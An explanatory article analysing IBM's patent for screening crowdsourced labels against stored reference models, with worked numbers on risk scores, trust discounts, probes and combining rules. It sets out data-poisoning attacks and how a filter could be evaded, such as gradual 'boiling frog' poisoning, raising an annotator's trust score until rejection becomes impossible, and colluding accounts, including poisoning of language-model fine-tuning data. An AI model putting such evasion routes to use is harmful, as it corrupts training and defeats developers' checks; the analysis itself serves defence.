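# Screening Crowdsourced Labels Against Reference Models Before Training

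## Why newly labelled data is screened before training

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, such as emails into "spam" and "not spam". Developers usually build one by collecting many items and having people, called annotators, give each item a category, called its label. An item and its label together are a labelled sample. A training procedure then adjusts the program, called the model, until its answers match the labels.

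Labels take time and money to make, so many developers get them from crowd workers, volunteers, or customers of a product already on sale. Some of these labels are wrong, and some may be deliberately wrong. Screening is the step where the developer checks each new labelled sample and decides whether to train on it.

One way to check a label is to see whether existing models would have predicted it. *Filter for harmful training samples in active learning systems* (Duesterwald, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a filter that compares each new label with the predictions of several stored models and lets the sample through only if the estimated risk is low enough. IBM filed the patent application in 2017. The patent reports no experiments, so evidence for or against the method has to come from elsewhere.

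### The labelling loop

Suppose a company sells a cat flap with a built-in camera. The flap should open for cats and stay shut for dogs, so the company needs a classifier that can tell them apart in photographs (the patent uses the same two animals). It starts with a few hundred labelled photographs and a much larger pool of unlabelled ones from its customers' back doors.

*PromptAL* (2025), a paper on training classifiers from few labels, describes a cycle in which the system picks a batch of photographs from an unlabelled pool and annotators label them. The batch then moves to the training set, and the developer retrains the model on the enlarged set. The cycle repeats until the annotation budget runs out. A budget of 1,000 labels, in batches of 50, allows 20 rounds.

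In active learning, the system picks the photographs that should improve the model most, rather than picking at random. These are often the ones with the lowest confidence. Confidence is the number, often a probability, that a model gives its predicted label to indicate how likely the label is to be correct. *Human-Machine Co-Boosted Bug Report Identification with Mutualistic Neural Active Learning* (2026), a paper on sorting software bug reports, describes the standard rule, uncertainty sampling. When there are two categories, this rule favours items whose predicted probability is close to 0.5. Real projects combine it with other rules. For *ALTO* (2026), a corpus of technology-facilitated gender-based violence in Arabic, French and Swahili, the researchers chose the first 50 to 100 items per language for variety alone. They chose later batches for both uncertainty and variety, and ended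 with roughly a thousand labelled items in each language.

Ground truth is the set of labelled samples that the system treats as correct and trains on. Despite the name, the set may contain errors.

The screen checks each annotator's answer before it is added to the ground truth. Duesterwald and colleagues point out that systems which learn while in use may assume that the person giving feedback is trustworthy, and do no more than routine cleaning. A screen can instead accept a new sample, discard it, or hold it until the system has more information about the annotator. Early mistakes matter because a sample that passes the screen influences every later model, and the screen will use some of those models to check new samples.

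### Reference models and trusted sets

The system checks each new label against stored models, called reference models. In the patent's main example, these are older versions of the classifier saved during training, but IBM also claims the use of models trained on different subsets of the ground truth. For each reference model, the system records whether the prediction matches the annotator's label and how high the confidence is. A mismatch at high confidence means high risk, which a formula converts into a score.

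A mismatch is limited evidence of a bad label, because a careful annotator will contradict the model whenever the model is wrong. Suppose a model labels 1,000 photographs "dog" with confidence 0.9, and that this confidence is accurate. Then 100 of them show cats, and such an annotator will contradict the model 100 times. At a confidence of 0.55, the annotator will contradict it 450 times. Active learning sends annotators these low-confidence photographs, so honest disagreement is routine. The patent's rating of only medium risk for a low-confidence mismatch therefore makes sense.

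Some developers also keep a trusted set, a collection of samples whose labels someone has verified independently. The company could measure each new model's accuracy on it, or slip a few of its photographs into an annotator's queue and compare the answers with the verified labels. The main advantage of a trusted set is that it doesn't depend on the goodwill of outsiders, but it is small and covers only the kinds of animal that somebody thought to include. Duesterwald and colleagues similarly object that earlier defences that relied on a test set miss attacks outside the set's scope.

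### Four sources of a surprising label

An annotator labels a photograph "cat", but every reference model predicts "dog" with a confidence of 0.9. This disagreement could have at least four causes.

A label may be wrong because the annotator made a slip. For example, an annotator on the three-hundredth picture of the evening might see a Labrador and press the wrong key. Mistakes like this are more or less random, and a second annotator would seldom repeat them.

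An annotator may also have a consistent bias, such as answering "cat" whenever a cat appears anywhere in a photograph, even if the main subject is a large dog. These errors are unintentional, but they all go in the same direction, so collecting more labels from the same person makes the problem worse. The patent covers biased annotators as well as hostile ones. Guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) wrote with the American NSA, CISA and FBI and with agencies in Britain and New Zealand also treats unintentional errors and statistical bias as data risks alongside deliberate attacks.

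In a poisoning attack, someone deliberately supplies training data that will make the trained model misbehave. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, classifies these attacks by the attacker's goal. In availability poisoning, the attacker wants to ruin the model for everyone. For example, a rival of the cat-flap company might mislabel large numbers of photographs. According to NIST, this may require a large share of bad samples, and the damage usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures.

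Targeted poisoning is meant to change a model's output on a few chosen inputs while leaving the rest unaffected. For example, a neighbour who wants his terrier to get through a cat flap controlled by the model needs several pictures of similar terriers labelled "cat" in the ground truth. The flap can still treat every other animal correctly. NIST considers mislabelling an effective method for an attacker who controls the labels. It also describes attacks in which the adversary controls the items but someone else labels them. Those labels may be correct, in which case screening for wrong labels will find very little.

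Either kind of attacker can also use gradual poisoning, or a boiling frog attack, making many small changes that each look harmless. The neighbour would start with the most cat-like dogs, wait for the model to shift, and work his way towards the terrier. Each label would then contradict the newest model only slightly. The IBM design keeps old versions because, unlike the newest model, a version from before the attack has not been shifted by it.

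A label may also be correct when the reference models' predictions differ from it. For example, an annotator may correctly label a photograph of a Sphynx, a breed with almost no fur, as a cat, while the models get it wrong because every cat in the ground truth so far has been furry. That photograph may be the most useful one in the batch because it shows a kind of cat missing from the existing data.

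In all four cases, the screen receives the same label "cat", prediction "dog" and number 0.9, none of which shows why the annotator chose the label. The definition of poison in Duesterwald and colleagues' patent doesn't separate the cases either. It counts a set of samples as poisonous if adding it makes the model "unlearn" earlier classifications, which a correction to an old mistake would also do.

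The patent makes some allowance for the Sphynx. It treats a sample from "a new area", far from anything in the ground truth, as medium-low risk if the model's confidence is low. This helps only if confidence drops on unfamiliar animals. In the example, confidence is 0.9, so the screening can't distinguish the Sphynx from an attack.

Watching how the data changes over time helps only up to a point, because data also changes for innocent reasons (a breed becomes fashionable, the company ships a new camera). Developers call this drift. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies suggest that gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change more likely to be an attack. That seems reasonable for a clumsy attacker, but a boiling frog attack, which alters the data gradually, would pass for drift under this rule. Isaac and Reno (2023), in *AI Product Security*, a primer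 by two Ericsson engineers, are more cautious. They advise developers to look for outliers that keep coming from the same few participants, but they treat these as a reason to investigate and concede that the check may not distinguish natural drift from poisoning.

### Two kinds of error

Since the screen has to decide without knowing the cause, it will sometimes decide wrongly, and it can do so in two ways.

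| | Screen accepts the sample | Screen rejects the sample |
|---|---|---|
| **Label is valid** | Correct: the Sphynx joins the ground truth as a cat | False rejection: the company throws the Sphynx away |
| **Label is wrong or poisoned** | False acceptance: the terrier joins the ground truth as a cat | Correct: the terrier stays out |

A sample on hold eventually ends up in one column or the other. The developer controls the balance by setting the threshold, the overall risk score above which the screen doesn't accept a sample. Lowering the threshold keeps out more terriers and more Sphynxes. A single threshold can avoid both errors only if every bad label scores higher than every good one, which isn't true in the example.

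Both errors can also lead to more errors of the same kind. If the screen rejects the first Sphynx, the next model trains on furry cats only and again predicts "dog", so the second Sphynx is rejected too. If enough mislabelled terriers get in, the new models learn to classify such terriers as cats. In one version of the design, Duesterwald and colleagues assume that the existing ground truth is correct and that new samples must not contradict it. Under that assumption, once the mislabelled terriers are part of the ground truth, an honest annotator who labels a terrier "dog" looks suspicious.

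### Who faces the problem now

Users of coding assistants, for example, produce feedback all day. In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), GitHub announced that from April 24, 2026 it would train its models on data from Free, Pro and Pro+ users of its assistant Copilot unless they opted out. This data may include the suggestions that users accept or modify and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Over the previous year, GitHub had already used such data from employees of its parent company, Microsoft, who were much easier to start with than the general public because the company knows them.

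Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its autocomplete model several times a day on users' decisions to accept or reject suggestions, as Jain (2025) explains in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. In a simplified version, the model receives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion and −0.25 for a rejected one, and training raises the average reward. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and releasing a new version and collecting data on it takes 1.5 to 2 hours. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company uses a similar method for Composer, its coding model, and releases a new version as often as every five hours.

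Before each release, Cursor tests the new Composer for significant regressions. These tests check the finished model, whereas the IBM filter checks each label before training. Cursor's tests should work well against general poisoning, which lowers overall scores. Targeted poisoning is harder to detect because the model can fail on a few chosen inputs without much effect on its average score.

The comparison with cats and dogs is limited because a photograph has a right answer, whereas a programmer may reject a suggestion just because she has changed her mind. Contributors also differ in how much they control. The cat-flap company picks the photographs, so the neighbour has to wait for a terrier to come up unless he can get his own pictures included. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) describes two ways in which developers collect conversations for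 fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model. In the first, people submit whole conversations, so an attacker writes both the questions and the answers. In the second, the developer hosts a chatbot and keeps what people type, so an attacker writes the questions and the chatbot answers them. The second gives an attacker less control, but both let strangers add to the training data, and the existing filters that the researchers tried missed most of their poisoned data.

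The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners call for verification every time new data or user feedback enters a model. Cursor has too much data for people to read it all, so most of the checking has to be automatic. Comparing new labels with stored models is an attractive option because the models already exist and the first check needs no second annotator. Whether it is good enough depends on how well disagreement with earlier models distinguishes bad labels from merely unusual ones.

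## How reference models score a label and a decision is reached

Evelyn Duesterwald, Yiyun Chen, Michael Desmond, Harold Ossher and David Piorkowski describe the IBM filter in US patent 10,977,562. They introduce nearly every step with "in some embodiments", meaning that a product could do it another way, and they name several functions without defining them. Three parts are specific enough to calculate with: a formula for the risk that one model assigns to a label, a rule for combining the risks from several models, and a formula that lowers the result for trusted annotators. The inventors report no experiments, so the best way to see how the filter would behave is to put numbers into these formulas.

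In the main example, each reference model classifies the newly labelled photograph, and the system turns each prediction into a reference-model risk score. It then combines these scores into an overall risk score and compares the result with the threshold to decide what to do with the sample.

### Scoring a label against one model

A reference model predicts a label and gives a confidence. The risk score equals the confidence if the predicted label differs from the annotator's, and minus the confidence if the two match. Scores therefore run from -1 (low risk) to 1 (high risk).

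Duesterwald and colleagues work through three cases. In each of them the annotator has supplied the label Blue.

| Model's prediction | Confidence | Risk score | Rating in the patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.9 | 0.9 | High |
| Blue | 0.9 | -0.9 | Low |
| Red | 0.2 | 0.2 | Medium |

The score is positive if the model's prediction matches the label and negative if it doesn't, and its size is the model's confidence in that prediction. For example, if the label isn't Blue, a prediction of Blue at 0.2 would score -0.2, though the patent doesn't include this case. "Medium" risk therefore means a score near zero, whether positive or negative.

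The patent also describes risk in words, and these ratings don't always match the formula. A classifier has low confidence near its decision boundary, the line where its prediction switches from one category to the other. The inventors rate a sample near the boundary as medium risk whichever label the model predicts, and the rating rises from medium-low to medium-high as the sample gets closer.

The formula assigns a higher risk closer to the boundary only when the annotator's label matches the model's. Suppose a model classifies a series of photographs as "dog", with confidence falling from 0.9 to 0.1 as they get closer to the boundary. If the annotator labels them all "dog", the risk rises from -0.9 to -0.1. If the annotator labels them all "cat", it falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Filters built from the description and from the formula would therefore rank contradictory labels near the boundary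 in opposite orders. The formula's order seems better, since a low-confidence prediction is weak evidence that the annotator is wrong.

There is a similar gap for unfamiliar samples. The patent's medium-low rating for a sample in a new area depends on its distance from the existing samples, but the formula has no term for distance. If the model predicts the wrong animal at confidence 0.2, a photograph gets a score of 0.2 whether it is halfway between the cats and the dogs or resembles neither. To treat these photographs differently, a developer would need a way to measure distance and a rule for how much risk to subtract, neither of which the patent contains.

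### What a confidence of 0.2 means

The Red/Blue cases are puzzling because a model can't predict Red with a confidence of 0.2 if confidence means plain probability. When a model chooses between two categories, its two probabilities add up to 1, so the larger one is at least 0.5. A model that gives Red a probability of 0.2 gives Blue 0.8 and predicts Blue.

A confidence of 0.2 could be the top probability only if there were at least five colours, because with *k* categories the top probability is at least 1/*k*. With exactly five, all the colours would have to tie. The patent mentions only Red and Blue. Its other example has only cats and dogs but includes scores of 0.10 and 0.30, so confidence there must be on some other scale.

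IBM never specifies a scale, but the obvious candidate is the margin, which *Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2021) describes as the difference in confidence between the top two predictions. For two categories, *Frugal Algorithm Selection* (2024) writes this as *x* - (1 - *x*), where *x* is the higher probability. A probability of 0.6 gives a margin of 0.2, a probability of 0.95 gives 0.9, and a tie gives 0. The conversions below assume that IBM uses the margin, which makes the patent's numbers possible.

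The choice of scale greatly affects which labels the threshold rejects. In the cat-and-dog example, the system accepts a sample only if its overall risk is within 0.50. On the margin scale, a score of 0.50 corresponds to a probability of 0.75, so a reference model can push a label over the threshold only if it gives the other category more than a 75% chance. With plain probabilities, every contradictory label would score at least 0.50, and the same threshold would reject all of them except in an exact tie. With just one reference model, the filter would accept only the labels that model would have given, so no annotator could correct it. A developer who copied the threshold from the patent without rescaling the confidence would build this filter by accident.

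### Scoring without retraining

The patent's claims, which define the owner's exclusive rights, describe each score as the risk associated with "adding" the sample to a reference model. This is misleading, because each model only classifies the photograph once and does not change.

The check therefore takes little computation. With four reference models, screening 1,000 labels takes 4,000 classifications. Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), an older defence that Duesterwald and colleagues criticise, retrains the model with the new data and rejects the data if accuracy on a test set falls. Checking 1,000 labels one at a time this way would take 1,000 rounds of training.

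The inventors define poison by its effect on the model, which a retraining test measures, but the IBM formula measures only how much a label disagrees with the reference models. A label that contradicts every reference model can still change nothing after retraining because a thousand other photographs outweigh it. A sample can also do harm when its label matches every model's prediction. For example, an attacker might submit a photograph of a real cat that includes a small printed symbol, hoping that the model will learn to treat the symbol as a sign of a cat. The label "cat" is correct, and if the reference models predict "cat" with a confidence of 0.9, the sample scores -0.9 and ranks among the safest in the batch.

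In the main claim, training happens only after the decision, when a model learns from the enlarged ground truth. This training step was added later. In the application as first published, *Filter for harmful training samples in online learning systems* (Duesterwald, Chen and colleagues, 2019), the claim's last step was adding the sample to the ground truth.

### Why old models stay in use

IBM keeps older versions to defend against gradual poisoning. Suppose the cat-flap company saves a version each month and checks every new label against the last four. The January version predates the attack. From February on, the neighbour submits pictures of cat-like dogs labelled "cat", and some pass the check. In May he submits a picture of a terrier like his own, again labelled "cat". The scores might look like this (the numbers are invented).

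| Reference model | Prediction | Confidence | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Dog | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| February | Dog | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| March | Dog | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| April | Dog | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The terrier would pass easily if it were checked only against the April version. The January version still classifies it as a dog with high confidence, because none of the neighbour's pictures were in that version's training data.

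The protection lasts only while the January version is one of the reference models. The inventors assess risk against "a predetermined number" of earlier models, so each new version replaces an old one. If the neighbour's milder pictures keep passing, the May version might predict "cat" at 0.1 and the June version at 0.3. By July, the four scores for the terrier would be 0.3, 0.1, -0.1 and -0.3. None is above 0.50, so the terrier would pass the screening.

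Old models therefore slow the attack down. If the filter used only the April version, the neighbour's next pictures could score up to 0.50 against a model that his earlier pictures had already shifted. If it rejects a label whenever any of the four scores is above 0.50, his pictures also have to score 0.50 or less against a model that is four versions old. The length of the delay depends on how often the company saves a version, which the patent doesn't specify. A company that saved one every five hours, the fastest pace at which Cursor releases its coding model, would replace all four in less than a day.

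Keeping the first version permanently would stop the window from moving. But that version was trained on a few hundred photographs, and its predictions would keep conflicting with annotators' labels for every kind of animal the company has added since.

IBM also claims an alternative in which the reference models are trained on different subsets of the ground truth. If the neighbour's pictures all fell into one of four separate sets, three of the models would never have seen them. This would help against a burst of poisoned samples from a single source, but less against an attacker whose samples are spread across all the sets.

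### Combining the scores

The system needs a single number to compare with the threshold. Duesterwald and colleagues suggest using the maximum, so that a high score from any one reference model makes the overall risk high. For the terrier in May, the maximum is 0.9, so the filter rejects it. The mean of the same four scores is 0.475, just inside the threshold, so a filter that averaged them would accept the terrier. The maximum suits gradual poisoning because the evidence is in the oldest model's score, and averaging dilutes it with scores from models that the attacker has already shifted.

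The disadvantage is that one model's confident wrong prediction is enough to reject a valid label, and each extra model adds another chance of this. The patent does not estimate how often either rule leads to a wrong decision.

The inventors also mention "more sophisticated" functions that would analyse how risk decays from one version to the next, but the patent doesn't include one. Such a function would be meant to detect patterns like the fall in the terrier's scores from 0.9 to 0.1.

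A worked example uses four reference models trained at different times and a threshold of 0.50. In it, an annotator called Ben labels one picture "dog", and another called Mary labels a different picture "cat".

| Label | Reference-model risk scores | Maximum | Mean | Result at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, "dog" | 0.45, 0.30, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.54 | Both rules reject |
| Mary, "cat" | 0.45, 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.31 | Both rules accept |

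The patent gives the mean for Ben's label as 0.49, which would let it through. But the inventors got that figure by averaging 0.40, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.80, with 0.40 in place of the 0.60 in Ben's list. The same passage also swaps the words "maximum" and "average". IBM presumably wanted to show that the choice of rule can change the decision. This is true for the terrier example, but the decision on Ben's label stays the same when his actual scores are used.

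Strangely, all eight scores in the example are positive. If they come from the patent's own formula, every model predicted "cat" for Ben's picture and "dog" for Mary's. On the margin scale, the model behind Ben's 0.80 gave "cat" a probability of 90%. But the three other annotators the system later asks all agree with Ben that the picture shows a dog. So the patent's main example of a risky label appears to be correct, and the filter would have discarded it on the risk score alone.

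Mary's label is accepted even though all four models contradict it, because none does so with a confidence above 0.45. The filter should work this way if it is to learn anything from annotators, but a mislabelled picture would be accepted in the same way.

### Accept, reject or hold

In the simplest version, the system accepts a sample if its score is within the threshold and rejects it if the score is higher. A rejection can also trigger an alert. In the fuller version, when a score is near the threshold, the system can hold the sample until it has learned more about the annotator, or send the sample to annotators the company already trusts.

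The developer decides how near a score must be to the threshold to count as close. The patent treats Mary's 0.45 as close to 0.50, so her label passes in one version of the example and goes on hold in another. It also describes Ben's label as close to the threshold, which fits his mean of 0.54 but not his maximum of 0.80. The other annotators' agreement can save Ben's label only if the system holds it. With the maximum rule and a narrow band around 0.50, the filter would reject his label without checking whether they agree.

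A wider band saves more labels but requires more answers. If one label in ten leads to three extra questions, each new label takes 1.3 answers on average, so 1,000 answers yield about 770 new labels.

The inventors also allow for a threshold that adapts, though they don't describe what would move it.

### Adjusting the risk for a trusted annotator

The company knows more about some annotators than others, and the filter can take this into account. Each annotator has a profile value *U* between 0 (untrustworthy) and 1 (completely trustworthy). The patent gives this formula for the adjusted risk, where max *R* is the highest of the reference-model scores:

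*F* = (1 - *U*)(max *R* + 1) - 1

Adding 1 moves the scores from the range -1 to 1 into the range 0 to 2. The formula then shrinks the result in proportion to trust and subtracts the 1 again. Without this shift, trust would make labels that match the models score as riskier. With *U* = 0.2, simple multiplication would raise a safe score of -0.9 to -0.72, while the formula lowers it to -0.92.

If an annotator has *U* = 0, *F* equals max *R*. If *U* = 1, *F* is -1 whatever the models predict. Duesterwald and colleagues suggest that an employee who deploys the system might have *U* = 1 and everyone else *U* = 0.2. For a member of the public with *U* = 0.2, a max *R* of 0.8 gives *F* = 0.8 × 1.8 - 1 = 0.44, and a max *R* of 0.9 gives *F* = 0.8 × 1.9 - 1 = 0.52. At a threshold of 0.50, the filter accepts the first label and rejects the second.

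Max *R* is at most 1, so *F* is at most 2(1 - *U*) - 1, or 1 - 2*U*. When *U* is 0.25, that maximum is 0.50. With a threshold of 0.50, the filter therefore can't reject a label from an annotator whose *U* is 0.25 or more, even if every reference model contradicts the label with complete confidence. IBM uses the formula and the threshold in separate examples and never combines them, so the inventors may not have intended them to be used together. But a developer who followed both examples would build a filter with this limit.

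| Profile value *U* | Highest possible *F* | max *R* needed for rejection at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | Above 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | Above 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | Above 0.875 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | Rejection impossible |
| 0.5 | 0 | Rejection impossible |
| 1 | -1 | Rejection impossible |

The suggested value for strangers, 0.2, is only just below the cut-off. At that value, a stranger's label is rejected only if a reference model gives the other category a probability of at least about 94%. If the neighbour can raise his *U* from 0.2 to 0.25 by labelling honestly for a while, he can then label any terrier as a cat without having the label rejected.

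Lowering the threshold *T* doesn't solve the problem, because annotators still become immune once *U* reaches (1 - *T*)/2. Keeping some control over an annotator with *U* = 0.7 would require a threshold below -0.4. At that level, a newcomer with *U* = 0 could get a label accepted only if every model predicted the same label with a confidence of at least 0.4, so no fixed threshold can suit both annotators.

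Some of the claims avoid this difficulty by dropping the discount. Under these claims, the system adds a sample only if the risk score and the annotator's trust score are each within their own threshold, so a trusted annotator's label can still be rejected because of its risk score. The drawback is that when the models are confidently wrong about a Sphynx cat, a vet who recognises it has no more influence than any other annotator.

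The patent also outlines a variant that tracks who caused each change in the model. Each reference model gets the profile value of the user whose changes produced it, and models from trustworthy users can count for more. In the neighbour's case, this would reduce the influence of the versions he had shifted, provided the company already distrusted him. It is unclear how this would work when hundreds of people contribute to each version, since the description assigns only one user to each model.

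### Testing annotators with probes

To set how much it trusts an annotator, a company can assign profile values by hand, as with the employee, or adjust them according to how risky the annotator's labels have been. The patent also describes a separate trust score, which the system updates using probes, which are questions that test annotators' reliability.

In a vertical probe, the system asks one annotator to label samples whose correct labels are presumed known. The number of samples depends on how suspicious the original label was and on the annotator's current trust score. In the patent's example, Ben labels three pictures correctly, so his agreement with the presumed labels is 1.0 and his trust score rises from 0.95 to 1.0.

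The system can choose probes that resemble the suspicious sample, which seems essential against targeted poisoning. The neighbour has no reason to lie about Siamese cats and Great Danes, so easy probes would only improve his reputation. When the probes are pictures of small, rough-coated dogs, labelling such a picture "cat" exposes him if it is a probe, and labelling it "dog" doesn't help his attack if it is an ordinary question. This works only if he can't tell which pictures are probes.

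The inventors let the system take probes, the questions it treats as having known answers, from the ground truth or from unlabelled samples for which it predicts a label with high confidence. In the second case, the system checks the annotator's answers against the model's predictions, which can be wrong. An honest annotator who correctly labels a Sphynx "cat" could lose trust for contradicting the same model error that made the label look risky.

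A horizontal probe sends the suspicious sample itself to several other annotators and measures how much they agree. For Ben's picture, the system asks Mary, Thomas and Jay, who all answer "dog". Agreement is 1.0, and Ben's trust score again goes from 0.95 to 1.0. The more suspicious a sample is, the more people the system sends it to. The system also sets the minimum agreement required for confirmation. If it requires unanimity, three annotators who are each right 90% of the time, independently of one another, will confirm a correct label only 73% of the time.

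Horizontal probes help when the models are the weak point, because other annotators can recognise a Sphynx even if no stored model can. They help less when the annotators are unreliable. Duesterwald and colleagues criticise earlier systems based on agreement between annotators for failing when several people coordinate an attack. Their own system has a similar weakness, since if the neighbour runs three accounts and the system happens to pick them, he confirms his own label. The patent partly addresses this by consulting only annotators above a minimum trust score and giving trusted annotators more weight.

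A "hybrid" policy combines the two kinds of probe by giving a vertical probe to each annotator the system picks for a horizontal one. A "bootstrap" policy favours horizontal probes while there is little ground truth and moves towards the hybrid policy as the ground truth grows. This order is reasonable because a new system has few reliable answers to test annotators with.

Probing can also change existing data. If an annotator contradicts a label already in the ground truth, the scores of whoever supplied it may change too. If the annotator's trust score is high compared with theirs, the system may relabel the sample. The inventors call this self-repairing. It could fix old labelling mistakes, but it would also let an attacker with a high enough trust score overwrite correct labels.

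The patent leaves open how much any of this changes a trust score. It refers to the necessary functions as F2 to F8, uses F6 for two different ones, and defines none of them. It gives no example of a wrong answer, so we can't tell whether one mistake would lower Ben's score by 0.05 or to zero. It also doesn't address whether real people answer probes the way they answer ordinary questions.

### When the system picks its own questions

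Active learning makes the filter's task harder because it selects items on which the newest model is close to a tie and so provides almost no evidence about the label. If that model gives "dog" a probability of 0.55, its confidence on the margin scale is 0.10. The label "dog" then scores -0.10 and the label "cat" scores 0.10. Neither score is close to 0.50, so the newest model gives no grounds for rejecting either label. A different measure of uncertainty wouldn't help. *Frugal Algorithm Selection* compares three (least confidence, margin and entropy), and with two categories they all depend only on the higher probability and pick the item closest to a tie.

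The older models may then determine the result under the maximum rule. If their confidence is also low, the filter accepts either label. Active learning provides an attacker with the photographs he would want to find, those for which the filter accepts either label.

The terrier's scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, from the oldest model to the newest, came from an attack, but the same scores could come from learning on correct labels. For example, the January version might have confidently classified hairless cats as dogs. Each month, annotators added a few short-haired and thin-coated cats, and each later version became less confident in the mistake. By May, the newest model is close to a tie on a picture of a Sphynx, so active learning sends the picture to an annotator, who correctly answers "cat". The filter rejects that label because the maximum score is still 0.9, from the January version's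 mistake.

A function that detects decaying risk would have the same problem, since risk decays in both cases. Giving less weight to older models would keep the Sphynx example but would also admit the terrier.

The difficulty is smaller when users decide which items get labels. The original title of IBM's patent referred to online learning, in which a system learns continuously from the people who use it, and the patent still describes end-user feedback as a source of training data. Someone who corrects the cat flap after it shuts out the family cat may be contradicting a prediction that the newest model made with high confidence. In that case the newest model also produces a strong score, but the score counts against an honest customer.

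The system holds a sample for probing when its risk score is close to the threshold. Active learning prefers samples near a tie between labels, and these will seldom score that close unless an older model has high confidence in the other label. An annotator could therefore supply many such labels without triggering a probe. The patent also has the system probe annotators each time they submit a set number of new labels, regardless of risk score. For the samples that active learning prefers, these routine probes may be the only test an annotator gets.

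## What probability says about combining scores and setting the threshold

A reference model flags a label if the risk score it gives that label is above the threshold. The patent's maximum rule rejects a label if any model flags it, while a more lenient filter would require flags from most or all of the models. The maximum rule's error rates depend on how often each model flags valid labels and how often it flags bad ones.

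### Any, most or all

Suppose the cat-flap company has four reference models, and each flags 5% of valid labels and 60% of bad ones (these numbers are invented). Suppose also that the models' errors are independent, so a mistaken flag from the January version doesn't make one from the February version more likely.

If each model independently flags a label with probability *f*, the chance that at least one of *n* models flags it is 1 - (1 - *f*)ⁿ, and the chance that all of them do is *f*ⁿ. With four models, the chance of at least three flags is 4*f*³(1 - *f*) + *f*⁴, since there are four ways to leave one model out. The maximum rule rejects a label if any model flags it. For a valid label, *f* is 0.05, so the rule rejects 1 - 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, of valid labels. For a bad label, *f* is 0.6, so it catches 1 - 0.4⁴, or 97.4%, of bad labels.

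The results for a batch of 10,000 labels, 100 of them bad, are as follows.

| Flags needed for rejection | Bad labels caught | Valid labels discarded | Share of rejected labels that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one (maximum rule) | 97 | 1,836 | 5% |
| At least two | 82 | 139 | 37% |
| At least three | 48 | 5 | 91% |
| All four | 13 | Fewer than 1 | 99.5% |

The maximum rule catches nearly all invalid labels, but 19 of every 20 labels it rejects are valid. Adding models makes this worse, and with ten models the rule would discard 40% of the valid labels.

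Most of the good labels that the maximum rule rejects have exactly one flag. About 1,713 labels have one flag, and only 15 of them (0.9%) are bad, compared with 1% of the whole batch. A single flag out of four is therefore weak evidence that the label is fine, because the three models that didn't flag it outweigh the one that did.

This calculation treats the four models as interchangeable, which understates the value of the maximum rule in a gradual attack, where only the oldest model may still flag the terrier. But in that case, the other three models add false rejections without catching any more bad labels. Using the oldest model alone would discard 495 valid labels instead of 1,836.

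### Models that make the same mistakes

Assuming that the models flag labels independently is optimistic. If the four models were identical, they would flag the same labels, and every rule would catch 60 bad labels and discard 495 valid ones.

Real models fall between full independence and full agreement. Suppose the four models always agree on 80% of labels and flag the other 20% independently. The correlation between any two models' flags is then 0.8, both among valid labels and among bad ones.

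| Flags needed | Independent: caught / discarded | Correlation 0.8: caught / discarded | Identical: caught / discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 97 / 1,836 | 67 / 763 | 60 / 495 |
| At least three | 48 / 5 | 58 / 397 | 60 / 495 |
| All four | 13 / fewer than 1 | 51 / 396 | 60 / 495 |

Correlation between the models makes the maximum rule less wasteful but also less effective. It does more harm to the other two rules, which were appealing because they discarded almost nothing. A label with four flags is bad 99.5% of the time when the models are independent, but only 11% of the time when their correlation is 0.8.

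Under a standard formula from survey statistics, *n* models with average correlation *ρ* are worth about *n*/(1 + (*n* - 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Four models with an average correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2. This effective number can't exceed 1/*ρ*, however many models a developer adds. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on combining unreliable solvers, gives the example of a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1, who are worth about ten. It also proves that if some shared circumstance makes most of the voters wrong together, adding more voters of the same kind never fixes those cases. A breed missing from every model's training data would be such a circumstance.

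Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect with nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent judges. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges, each as accurate as these models, would have reached 99.99%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

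Those models came from different developers, whereas IBM's reference models are mostly successive versions of one classifier, so there is far less reason to expect them to differ. If the company had 10,000 labelled photographs in January and adds 500 a month, the January version's training data makes up 87% of the April version's. A photograph that misleads one version will usually mislead the next. *Hidden Clones* (2026), on voting among models that handle both images and text, shows that a large family of models with almost perfectly correlated errors contributes about one effective vote. Successive versions should be close to that, except on the kinds of picture for which the training data changed. This is an inference from shared data, since none of these papers measured saved versions of a single classifier.

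A company with a trusted set could measure the correlation between its four model versions' errors, rather than guess it, to see whether the extra three are worth running. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studies panels of models that decide which labels to keep, defines the correlation using errors on samples with trusted labels.

### What each mistake costs

None of these rules is best in general, because the choice depends on what the two errors cost. Let *p* be the probability that a label is bad, *C*fr the cost of a false rejection and *C*fa the cost of a false acceptance. Rejecting the label costs (1 - *p*)*C*fr on average, and accepting it costs *pC*fa. Rejection is cheaper when

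*p* > *C*fr / (*C*fr + *C*fa)

If accepting a bad label is as harmful as rejecting a valid one, the company should reject labels that are more likely bad than valid. If accepting a bad label is ten times as harmful, it should reject any label whose probability of being bad is above 1/11, or about 9%.

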